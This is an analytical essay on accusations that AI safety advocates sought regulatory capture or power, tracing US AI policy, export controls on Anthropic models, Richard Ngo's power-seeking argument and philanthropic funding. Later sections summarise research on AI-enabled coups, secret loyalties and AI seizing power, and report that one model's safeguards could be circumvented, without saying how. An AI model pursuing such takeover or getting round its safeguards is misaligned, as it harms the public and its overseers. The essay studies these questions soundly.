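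### The charge in office, 2025

The month after Trump repealed Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, and to consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This advice, which restated the charge of regulatory capture, is sound. But the big companies had mostly opposed SB 1047, so a government that was suspicious only of incumbents asking for rules would overlook those opposing them.

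David Sacks, an investor and former PayPal executive whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, directed the accusation at Anthropic. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a cofounder of the company, published an essay describing AI systems as more like something grown than made, and not fully understood by their makers. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. Pietsch (2025) reported the exchange for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Weeks later Sacks appeared on a16z's podcast episode *David Sacks* (2025), which the firm advertised as exposing a "regulatory capture playbook".

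Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that, after many years of judging corporate claims, he did not think Clark or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was faking. This answers the charge of fear-mongering but not the charge of regulatory capture. Albergotti also quoted Liron Shapira, a safety advocate whose complaint was nearly the reverse of Sacks's. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought the company made the race look acceptable by taking part in it.

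In November Sacks widened the accusation to the whole safety movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had spent $1 billion. He relied on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups working on extinction risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, the funder associated with Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. As evidence that the spending had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

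Open Philanthropy answered that it saw enormous potential in AI as well as risks, and that leaders in both parties shared its concern. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about. This is a good objection to Sacks's use of the poll, because if donors had caused Americans' distrust of AI, Americans should mainly fear what the donors paid to warn them about. China and the United States also differ in too many other ways for one gap in a poll to measure the effect of anyone's spending. Weiss-Blatt's tracing of the money is more solid, since it shows that a large part of the movement depends on a few rich people.

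Congress would not pass a ban on state AI laws, so on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over such laws and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Sacks was to help draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. A president can't strike down a state law by executive order, so the order relied mostly on the threat of lawsuits and lost funds.

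Supporters of the order argued, as a16z had about SB 1047, that startups could not afford to follow many different sets of rules. The order moved power over AI from state legislatures to Washington, an odd result for people who feared centralized control, but it gave no federal official a veto over what anyone built. Adam Thierer, for one, could support a single national policy without contradicting himself, because he had asked for a light national framework modeled on the internet policy of the 1990s when he testified to Congress in March 2024, at a hearing on Biden's alleged overreach.

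### The Pentagon and the June order

In February 2026 the government moved against Anthropic over military use of its Claude models, a separate dispute from the one over state laws. The company refused to lift its bans on using the models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems, and defended the label in court. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

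Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, called the Pentagon's actions unconstitutional retaliation. They wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. The dispute also complicates the charge about enforcement, since a company known for its concern with safety refused to assist in surveillance and the government punished it for that.

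Sacks brought back Andreessen's story during the dispute. On March 1 he posted the clip from the Weiss interview and said that Anthropic had since hired the officials behind the plan. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, reported this with approval. Andreessen had not publicly identified the people he met. Sacks may have known who they were, but he used a disputed memory of unnamed officials as evidence against a company that had taken no part in the meetings.

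In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and held it back from general release. This changed minds inside the administration. By May, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models, and the rules looked much like Biden's. Biden's AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office, would review the models. The administration had renamed it the year before while complaining about regulation "under the guise of national security".

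Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, made the arrangement formal. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that national security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified as a frontier model and, if it did, give the government access up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order stated that nothing in it authorized "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without a statute.

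*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that Trump's order is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's, because officials would measure what a model can do instead of the computation used to train it. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an opponent who called the order a major win for safety-minded officials and a significant loss for the "Sacks/accelerationist wing". What people describe as the administration's reversal was therefore partly one faction's defeat by another.

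### Two models withdrawn

Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, on Tuesday, June 9. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor, told the White House on Thursday that people could get around the model's safeguards. A person familiar with the discussions said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. On Friday the Treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff and other senior officials met to discuss the model. After officials had tried for about 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and failed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

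The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly establish which users were American. It said the flaw was minor and that other companies' models had similar ones, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). A senior official instead blamed the controls on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That justification is uncomfortable because it makes the decision depend partly on how well a chief executive gets along with officials. The government lifted the controls after nineteen days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 (Addington 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

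When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to do so without approval, according to a report cited by The Economist. On June 26 OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad release on July 8. Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, told his followers the delay was "bad news".

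### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, called this de facto licensing. His think tank is close to the Democratic Party, and he had reasons to distrust Trump, but he conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objected mainly to the secrecy. Officials finished the framework for early access in August and didn't publish it. Conner wrote that a president could therefore let the Republican National Committee try a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats without anyone finding out. His example is hypothetical, but no published rule forbids a president from doing this.

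In October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments.

People with very different politics concluded that the administration had created a form of licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described the June order as involuntary licensing presented as voluntary. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, said that an administration that had long railed against licensing regimes had produced "the worst version of one", since it acted after release and without any agreed test. The legal basis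 was also doubtful. A writer for the Harvard Law Review blog called export-control law a "strained fit", and in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded a Biden rule that would have created a category of controlled exports for model weights.

The informal system gave officials more discretion than the rules that critics had fought in 2023 and 2024.

| | Who decided on release | Standard | What a company could do if it disagreed |
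|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | The developer | None for release; reports on training above 10^26 FLOP | Release the model anyway |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, at the risk of a lawsuit | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, for models above published thresholds | Defend itself before a judge |
| Federal practice, summer 2026 | White House and Commerce Department officials | An unpublished framework, backed by the threat of export controls | Mainly negotiate |

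Even Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 licensing plan would have needed an act of Congress and would have left decisions about licenses to an independent body.

The controls hurt the leading companies more than they protected them. Dean Ball, who had written much of the administration's AI Action Plan, had a stake in the matter because he joined OpenAI that June, as adakonig notes in *The Wrong Lever*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he explained that a developer recovers a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, the nineteen days without Fable 5 used up about a sixth of it. A delay like this helps the second-place company. But the early customers for GPT-5.6 were hand-picked companies, and a startup that can't get a new model until July is at a disadvantage against a large firm that has had it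 since June. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that such measures could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while the government neglected the defenses of ordinary computer networks.

Some critics of Anthropic still thought it could achieve regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* noted that the company had long asked governments for "authority with teeth" to block unsafe models. The companies now wanted a more predictable process, so Congress might give Anthropic the formal system it had asked for. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in an industry that had bet heavily on Trump were yearning for Biden-style regulation. After one improvised ban, Anthropic may well prefer a clear law, though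 it is hard to believe that it planned to get one by having its best product banned.

### Which critics held to their argument?

Thierer was consistent, as far as his position can be tested. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he attacked Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the big AI companies, and reported that senior Trump officials had discussed taking shares in them. He rejected both ideas as versions of the same mistake. He published the essay on June 8, four days before the export controls, so it shows his view of government ownership under Trump but not of the ban on Fable 5. In September, he and Nicholas Thielman made the old accusation against a new bill from the left in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*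 (2026).

Other free-market critics also objected when their own side was in power. In 2025, Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* faulted Trump for letting Biden's export rule on chips and models go ahead, though the administration later rescinded it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued against letting the Republican White House vet models before release. It reasoned that a company that needs an official's approval to earn money will make concessions to get it, and expected that these might start with safety and end with what a model is allowed to say. In 2023, when Democrats held the White House, Brian Chau had similarly predicted that the state would capture AI companies and use them to censor people.

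Andreessen's position is less clear. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 he had mocked supporters of closed AI as "AI authoritarians" and said he did not want the government to intervene. When he complained to Rogan that banks had closed technology founders' accounts under political pressure, he objected that there were no written rules, no court and no appeal. That objection also fits the events of summer 2026 fairly well. In February 2026, four months before the export controls, Horowitz still called restricting knowledge "a very dangerous idea in general", but he was talking about Biden's officials. Peter Thiel's July essay on the Antichrist came out weeks after a government had forced an AI model off the market in the name of safety. The essay doesn't mention the episode, though he may have finished it earlier.

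Sacks went from accusing Anthropic of inventing dangers to bring about regulation to supporting a ban, eight months later, because the company wasn't taking a danger seriously enough. By June 2026 he had left his post as AI adviser and was co-chair of the president's council on science and technology. Two days after the export controls took effect, he defended them, saying that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and that the government would lift the controls once the company did.

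Sacks has a partial defense. A company can exaggerate distant risks in public and still be careless with its own product, and a demonstrated flaw is better evidence than a prediction. Chau had complained in 2023 that safety advocates offered only hypothetical catastrophes, and a critic who held that view could consistently accept controls once someone had demonstrated a flaw. This justifies acting against a danger, but not acting without a published standard against one company that says its rivals' models have the same weakness. Sacks had objected to state laws that would have given developers far more warning and more legal protection than Anthropic got.

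Sacks accepted government control when his own side exercised it, which is a reason to doubt his accusations about other people's motives. His reversal also matters for the 2024 meetings, because the public has to rely on interested people for accounts of them. Sacks did not attend those meetings, so his repetition of the story adds no evidence, and the case still rests on the word of Andreessen and Horowitz.

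The events of 2026 support the argument that officials with power over AI releases will use it arbitrarily. Within two weeks of disclaiming any licensing power, the government forced a company to withdraw a model for reasons it has never fully published. Readers can check this argument without trusting Sacks, so the reversal doesn't weaken it. Opponents of licensing can fairly say that safety advocates had given too little thought to who would be president when such powers existed.

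The same events also count against the critics' belief that defeating licensing bills would keep the government out of AI. No licensing bill had passed, but officials intervened using export-control law, which had been available all along, and a company's fear of what they might do next. They didn't need to monitor home computers, because both developers kept their models on their own servers and a few telephone calls were enough. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model this way.

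The government also had a reason to control AI that did not come from safety advocates. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that the idea of a race with China encourages the government to review and license American AI by making the technology a matter of national security. Andreessen had praised Trump in July 2024 for understanding that America had to win that race. Officials who believe that AI will decide which country is strongest are unlikely to leave its release to the companies, even if they don't know the safety advocates' arguments.

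## Were safety advocates seeking power for themselves?

Few of the critics claimed outright that safety advocates wanted power for themselves. Howard and Thierer argued about consequences, Thiel thought the people he denounced didn't know whom they were serving, and Sacks mostly accused one company. The most careful argument that the movement seeks power came from Richard Ngo, who was close to the movement and worked at OpenAI at the time. He published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* in July 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates discuss strategy.

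### Ngo's argument

Ngo called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its members want the power for. He didn't think this made them selfish, or even wrong, since nobody gets much done without some influence. His examples were:

- raising a lot of money
- gaining influence inside governments and companies
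- trying to control which values AI systems learn
- favoring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants
- keeping research and model weights unpublished
- recruiting students, some of them still in high school

He thought the community did this more than most other advocacy groups. Its members judge actions mainly by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. Many of them also believe that the rest of the world will not act until it is too late, so they see a need for a central plan. And they focus on a small elite with similar motives, partly because the movement is young and its subject is abstract.

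Outsiders can't check any of these motives. Someone raising $100 million to protect the world will at first act much like someone raising it to run the world. So people look at who would end up with more power, and often resist a policy on that basis even when the arguments for it are good. Ngo considered this a useful habit, because people who want power often think up the arguments afterwards. He listed resistance that safety advocates had already met, including attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism and an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI.

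He expected the struggles to get harder as more people realized that control over AI is an important kind of power, because people who are extremely good at winning such struggles would join in. He advised safety advocates to work more on informing the public and on ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also thought they should care less about whether officials already shared their fears and more about whether those officials were competent.

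Ngo later added a point he thought might be the most important in practice: people who believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well will be inclined to control others, because others might spoil the plan. When the others resist, these people become more worried and seek still more control. He thought nobody should think this way except possibly the president of the United States.

Ngo's argument is a good description of how Bostrom arrived at the freedom tag and Yudkowsky at the pivotal act. Both started from a disaster that a single careless or malicious actor could cause, and anyone who starts there will see every free actor as a danger. But the argument doesn't show that they were wrong about the disaster. If one failure would kill everyone, it may not be enough to make helpful contributions and hope that the world cooperates.

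### What his readers objected to

The first version of the essay did not mention that Ngo worked for OpenAI. Readers quickly complained, and he added a disclaimer. One reader wrote that Ngo's own employer was trying to acquire far more power than any company before it, and that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to prevent that. Ngo answered that everyone already knows AI companies seek power. That is probably true, but it doesn't address the objection, because a campaign group that gains influence by restraining OpenAI may leave power less concentrated than before.

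Another reader doubted that safety advocates were unusually power-seeking, and asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought less power. Ngo said he wasn't sure, but that he had only compared safety advocates with "most" groups. He said he would now add the movement's rapid growth to his reasons. Neither measured how much power any group sought. A third reader imagined a woman who goes to a networking event to find a job in housing policy, and thought it absurd to call this power-seeking. Ngo agreed about one event, but said it would be different if she took every opportunity to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find.

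Advocates can also ask somebody else to use power without gaining much themselves, as when a person urges the US government to stop dangerous AI projects. Ngo replied that most proposals for safety rules would let safety people decide which models companies may release. This was a reasonable prediction in 2024, since an agency needs experts and few other people had studied the subject. But the officials who forced a model off the market in June 2026 belonged to an administration that had spent much of the previous year attacking safety advocates.

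The readers also argued about Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. One recalled that around 2004 MIRI had talked openly about building and running a powerful AI itself, and only gradually moved to discussing what somebody else should do with one. That AI was supposed to act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had longer to think. Another reader answered that judging today's institute by those plans was like judging people by their high-school essays about becoming president.

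Those early plans come closest to directly supporting the charge that safety advocates wanted power for themselves. However good the intentions of the institute's members, the plans would have given overwhelming power to a handful of people nobody had chosen. But by 2025 the institute was drafting a treaty that assigned inspections to the American and Chinese governments. Ngo still described it as a group that promotes policies which strongly centralize power. That description is fair, but under the treaty those governments would hold the power, not the institute.

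### Money and fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created the year before. Ngo later wrote about this kind of conduct in general terms.

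The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal also had a Horizon fellow, who had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. Blumenthal had just published his licensing plan with Hawley, and his office wouldn't say whether the fellow was helping with it. A spokesperson said the senator makes his own decisions.

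Open Philanthropy had also given large sums to research groups and to one AI company:

| Recipient | Grants reported by Politico |
|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 |
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 |
| RAND Corporation | $15.5 million in April and May 2023, for work on AI and biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
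| Horizon | Nearly $3 million in 2022 |

The grants total about $150 million, nearly two-thirds of it for the Georgetown center. This is much less than the $1 billion Sacks later claimed for the whole movement, but it was a lot of money in a field where Congress had few experts of its own.

Politico also obtained a private email, which is better evidence of conduct than a public statement. On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal to several people in a network of policy groups. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. A safety researcher was privately promoting licensing in Congress about a month before Altman publicly asked the Senate for it. Voters had no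 chance to ask who was behind the proposal, though people often circulate drafts in private.

The organizations rejected most of the criticism. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program did not pursue particular policies or test applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that it valued ideological diversity. Both men pointed out that other organizations also pay for congressional fellows, which a 1970 law allows. Zwetsloot hoped that Congress would one day hire enough experts to make such programs unnecessary.

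Levine and Moskovitz also denied that anyone was motivated by money. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and he promised to put any returns into his philanthropy. This is a good answer to an accusation of greed but a weaker one to an accusation of seeking influence, because philanthropists gain influence by giving money away. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked people to imagine that a pro-Israel lobby had funded foreign policy experts in Congress through a separate foundation. Many people who approved of Horizon's fellows would probably have wanted that arrangement disclosed, and the same standard should apply to both.

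Fortune (2023) said Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly". That word fits Alstott's email better than the fellowships, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Moskovitz and Tuna's other foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Senator Jim Banks, one of the Republicans who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips, a cause that many effective altruists support. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped.

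According to the Washington Examiner, though, some fellows had published essays that criticized apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposed heavy regulation. That makes it less likely that the funder was trying to install obedient staff. The program looks more like an effort to get as many offices as possible to take one subject seriously, which is still a way of gaining influence.

The accusation continued after the fellowships had become well known. In October 2026, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, described a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It described a network of political action committees, charities, research groups and campaigners. But people who want a law normally plan how to persuade the public and work through organizations to do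 it. Critics have a real complaint if those people hide who is paying, but not just because they planned.

### The safety advocates who founded AI companies

Safety advocates gained far more power by building AI than by lobbying. In the Palladium magazine essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) traced three leading AI companies back to safety advocates.

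DeepMind, which Google later bought, got its first investment from Peter Thiel. Thiel was then a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and he met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, who later helped found the Future of Life Institute, was another important early investor. Thiel was therefore helping to pay for both Yudkowsky's warnings and the research Yudkowsky was warning about, some fourteen years before he called Yudkowsky a legionnaire of the Antichrist.

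OpenAI came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute organized. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter about AI safety there, and months later both helped found OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, received a seat on OpenAI's board when his organization gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

In 2021 Daniela and Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, citing concerns about AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX soon invested $500 million in the company. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela and had been Dario's roommate, gave up his OpenAI board seat because of the conflict of interest. The board replaced him with his former employee Helen Toner, who took part in the directors' failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

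Landau-Taylor thought safety advocates had brought about what they feared, because telling everyone that superintelligence was possible and enormously powerful had inspired ambitious people to build it. He wrote that in 2013 he had asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, why their campaign wouldn't have this effect. By his account, both admitted that it might, and neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk. He also expected that once politicians believed AI would decide the future, they would pay the military to develop it, probably with the same researchers.

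He then questioned the motive for slowing AI down, arguing that extra years are useful only if society will handle AI better later, and that American institutions were getting worse. He said delay would make sense, though, if "you plan to take power personally, and need more time". He also claimed that many safety advocates had once believed they were more fit to govern than others. Followers of Yudkowsky's writing on rationality hoped to train themselves to think better than other people, but had largely given this up by about 2017. Effective altruists thought they were less selfish than others until 2022, when police arrested Bankman-Fried for fraud.

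Safety advocates mainly want time for researchers to find out how to keep a superhuman AI under control, and that work could progress even while Congress deteriorated. Landau-Taylor mentions this reason but then judges delay almost entirely by the quality of government, which leaves a gap in his argument. His history is more damaging to the advocates, because people who feared an AI race helped start three of the companies now in it, and some of them have become very powerful as a result.

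That history doesn't settle what they wanted. Someone might start a careful AI company out of a sincere belief that a careless one will otherwise build superintelligence first, but someone who wanted to run the most important company in the world would also have a reason to start it and to say the same things about it. Only cases in which the two motives called for different actions could distinguish them.

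In a few cases, safety advocates passed up power or advantage. In June 2023, when licensing would probably have helped Anthropic against newcomers, its cofounder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, became a trustee of Anthropic that year and stepped down months later to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Anthropic lost its standing with the Pentagon in 2026 rather than allow its models to be used for mass surveillance. However, the company has kept building more capable models throughout, and it benefits commercially from doing so whether or not its founders are frightened.

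Safety advocates also disagreed with one another about regulation. SB 1047, which many of them supported, would have left enforcement to California's attorney general and the courts. MIRI's draft treaty would have made Anthropic's most advanced work illegal. A united group seeking power for itself would be unlikely to try to outlaw the work of its most successful members. In the discussion of his essay, Ngo compared such differences to those between Episcopalians and Baptists, which matter greatly to the members and little to an atheist in the same town. He argued that rival factions can each seek power and still help one another gain it. But this makes it hard to say what conduct could count against his description.

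Safety researchers still take positions of influence in AI companies. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, where he would serve on the committee that oversees safety. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge every developer "by externally verifiable behavior and results". This is roughly how Ngo said outsiders already judge, and the same standard applies to Christiano's own time on the board.

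### Research on concentrated power

Before anyone accused safety advocates of seeking power, some of them had published warnings about people like them gaining it. Examples are Bostrom's 2005 note on singletons, Andrew Critch's 2022 essay against pivotal acts and Cullen O'Keefe's early work on AGI and centralized power. Advocates who wanted power for themselves would have had little reason to publish such warnings. Nobody invented the worry for public relations, but these were separate pieces by individuals.

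More detailed work came after the accusations. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, December 2024) considered whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build AGI. Several plans for governing AI involved doing so. According to a summary by Forethought, the research group that published the paper, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that this would probably do more harm than good because of the risk of concentrated power, though they were very uncertain. They preferred to look for safeguards that would help with either one project or several.

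The paper doesn't answer Howard, however. It used "centralization" to mean a single project doing all the basic training of the most advanced models, so rules on who may begin a large training run did not count. Someone can oppose that kind of monopoly and still want the licenses that open-source developers feared. The argument for having several projects assumed that a good version of that arrangement would probably include such rules.

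*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) deals more directly with abuse by insiders, explaining how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. In one scenario, senior people in an AI company or a government get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build up their power until they can stage a coup. The report recommends that AI companies enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

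This comes close to Howard's fear that licensed insiders would keep the full models while everyone else got a restricted service. The report's remedy is much narrower than his, since it would share a system with several institutions rather than publish its weights. But the report treats the leaders of AI companies, including those who talk most about safety, as possible usurpers. It also came from within the network that critics distrusted. Davidson had worked at Open Philanthropy and at the British government's AI Security Institute. He considered AI-enabled coups about as important a danger as AI seizing power by itself, and much more neglected. His view that the danger was neglected supports the critics.

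Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a case in which the developers' good intentions would be the only protection. If AI improves very quickly, the first project to build AGI could at some point determine what happens to the rest of the world. It might then return power to others, for example by publishing its models, but "that would be the project's choice". Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want limits on the project before it succeeds, even if friends are running it.

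All three Forethought authors wrote after critics had spent more than a year accusing safety advocates of centralizing power, and Ngo had recommended work of this kind five months before the first paper appeared. They may have been responding to the criticism. That wouldn't make the work insincere, and if they had been writing only for public relations, they probably wouldn't have suggested checks on the movement's own allies. But most of the people who wrote these reports don't run AI companies or give out the grants, so the reports are weak evidence about what company leaders and grantmakers want.

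Some who work on safety inside the industry have made a similar case. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher written after a conversation with Altman, warns against thinking that the "good guys must win". It notes that there really were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, but that the measures taken against them were not worth the loss of freedom. The post also criticizes a passage in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei imagined AI systems deciding how to distribute resources among people, saying that this looked rather like a benevolent dictatorship.

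### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

That passage became part of a public quarrel in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. They think that once a machine is clearly better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

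Mills collected several of Amodei's remarks. In February Amodei had told the New York Times that people would want AI to take over the decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A lawsuit had revealed an Anthropic slide, several years old, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

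Rival executives presented themselves as defenders of human control. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thought it was good. He had made the same distinction in an October lecture at Harvard, where he said that people in the industry agree on this future because they think it is inevitable, and that he despised the idea (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), in his own name rather than OpenAI's.

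Anthropic's spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and as writing that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposed, and letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its story.

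Amodei's distinction explains the remark about life-critical cases fairly well. It doesn't explain the economy he imagined in 2024, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered that economy as one possibility and was quite uncertain about it, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. The slide is poor evidence of what the company wants now, and Mills's account of the employees' views rests on unnamed sources. The critics were also competitors, and Castro observed that Altman's stated position was close to Amodei's.

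The dispute was about giving power to AI, which is different from taking it for oneself. But giving power to an AI can also give power to whoever trains it. If an AI distributed a country's resources, the company that had shaped its values would have made many of the decisions in advance, even if no employee ever gave it an order. Ngo had listed the wish to control AI's values as an example of power-seeking for much the same reason.

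The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the argument had missed Amodei's most important decision. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) wrote that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, and that Amodei had made that choice for everyone while believing the technology might cause human extinction. In September a CBS interviewer had asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because one government could abuse it as easily as a company could. When she asked whether he would hand over Anthropic, he retreated to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which he thought would take years to set up.

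His fear of a single government was reasonable, especially since one had forced his models off the market three months earlier without a published standard. But his answer leaves Anthropic in charge of its own technology in the meantime, and he has said that the kind of AI he worries about could arrive in 2027. Lovely's objection applies to Altman and Wang too, since nobody voted for their projects.

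## How much did the accusation damage safety advocacy?

Between 2023 and early 2025, safety advocates lost the fights over licensing, SB 1047 and Biden's order. The accusation that advocates wanted power may have contributed, but technology companies also lobbied hard in those years, many officials feared losing to China, and opponents of regulation won the 2024 election. These causes are hard to separate. The founders of a16z, for example, both made the accusation and paid for campaigns against AI rules, usually at the same time.

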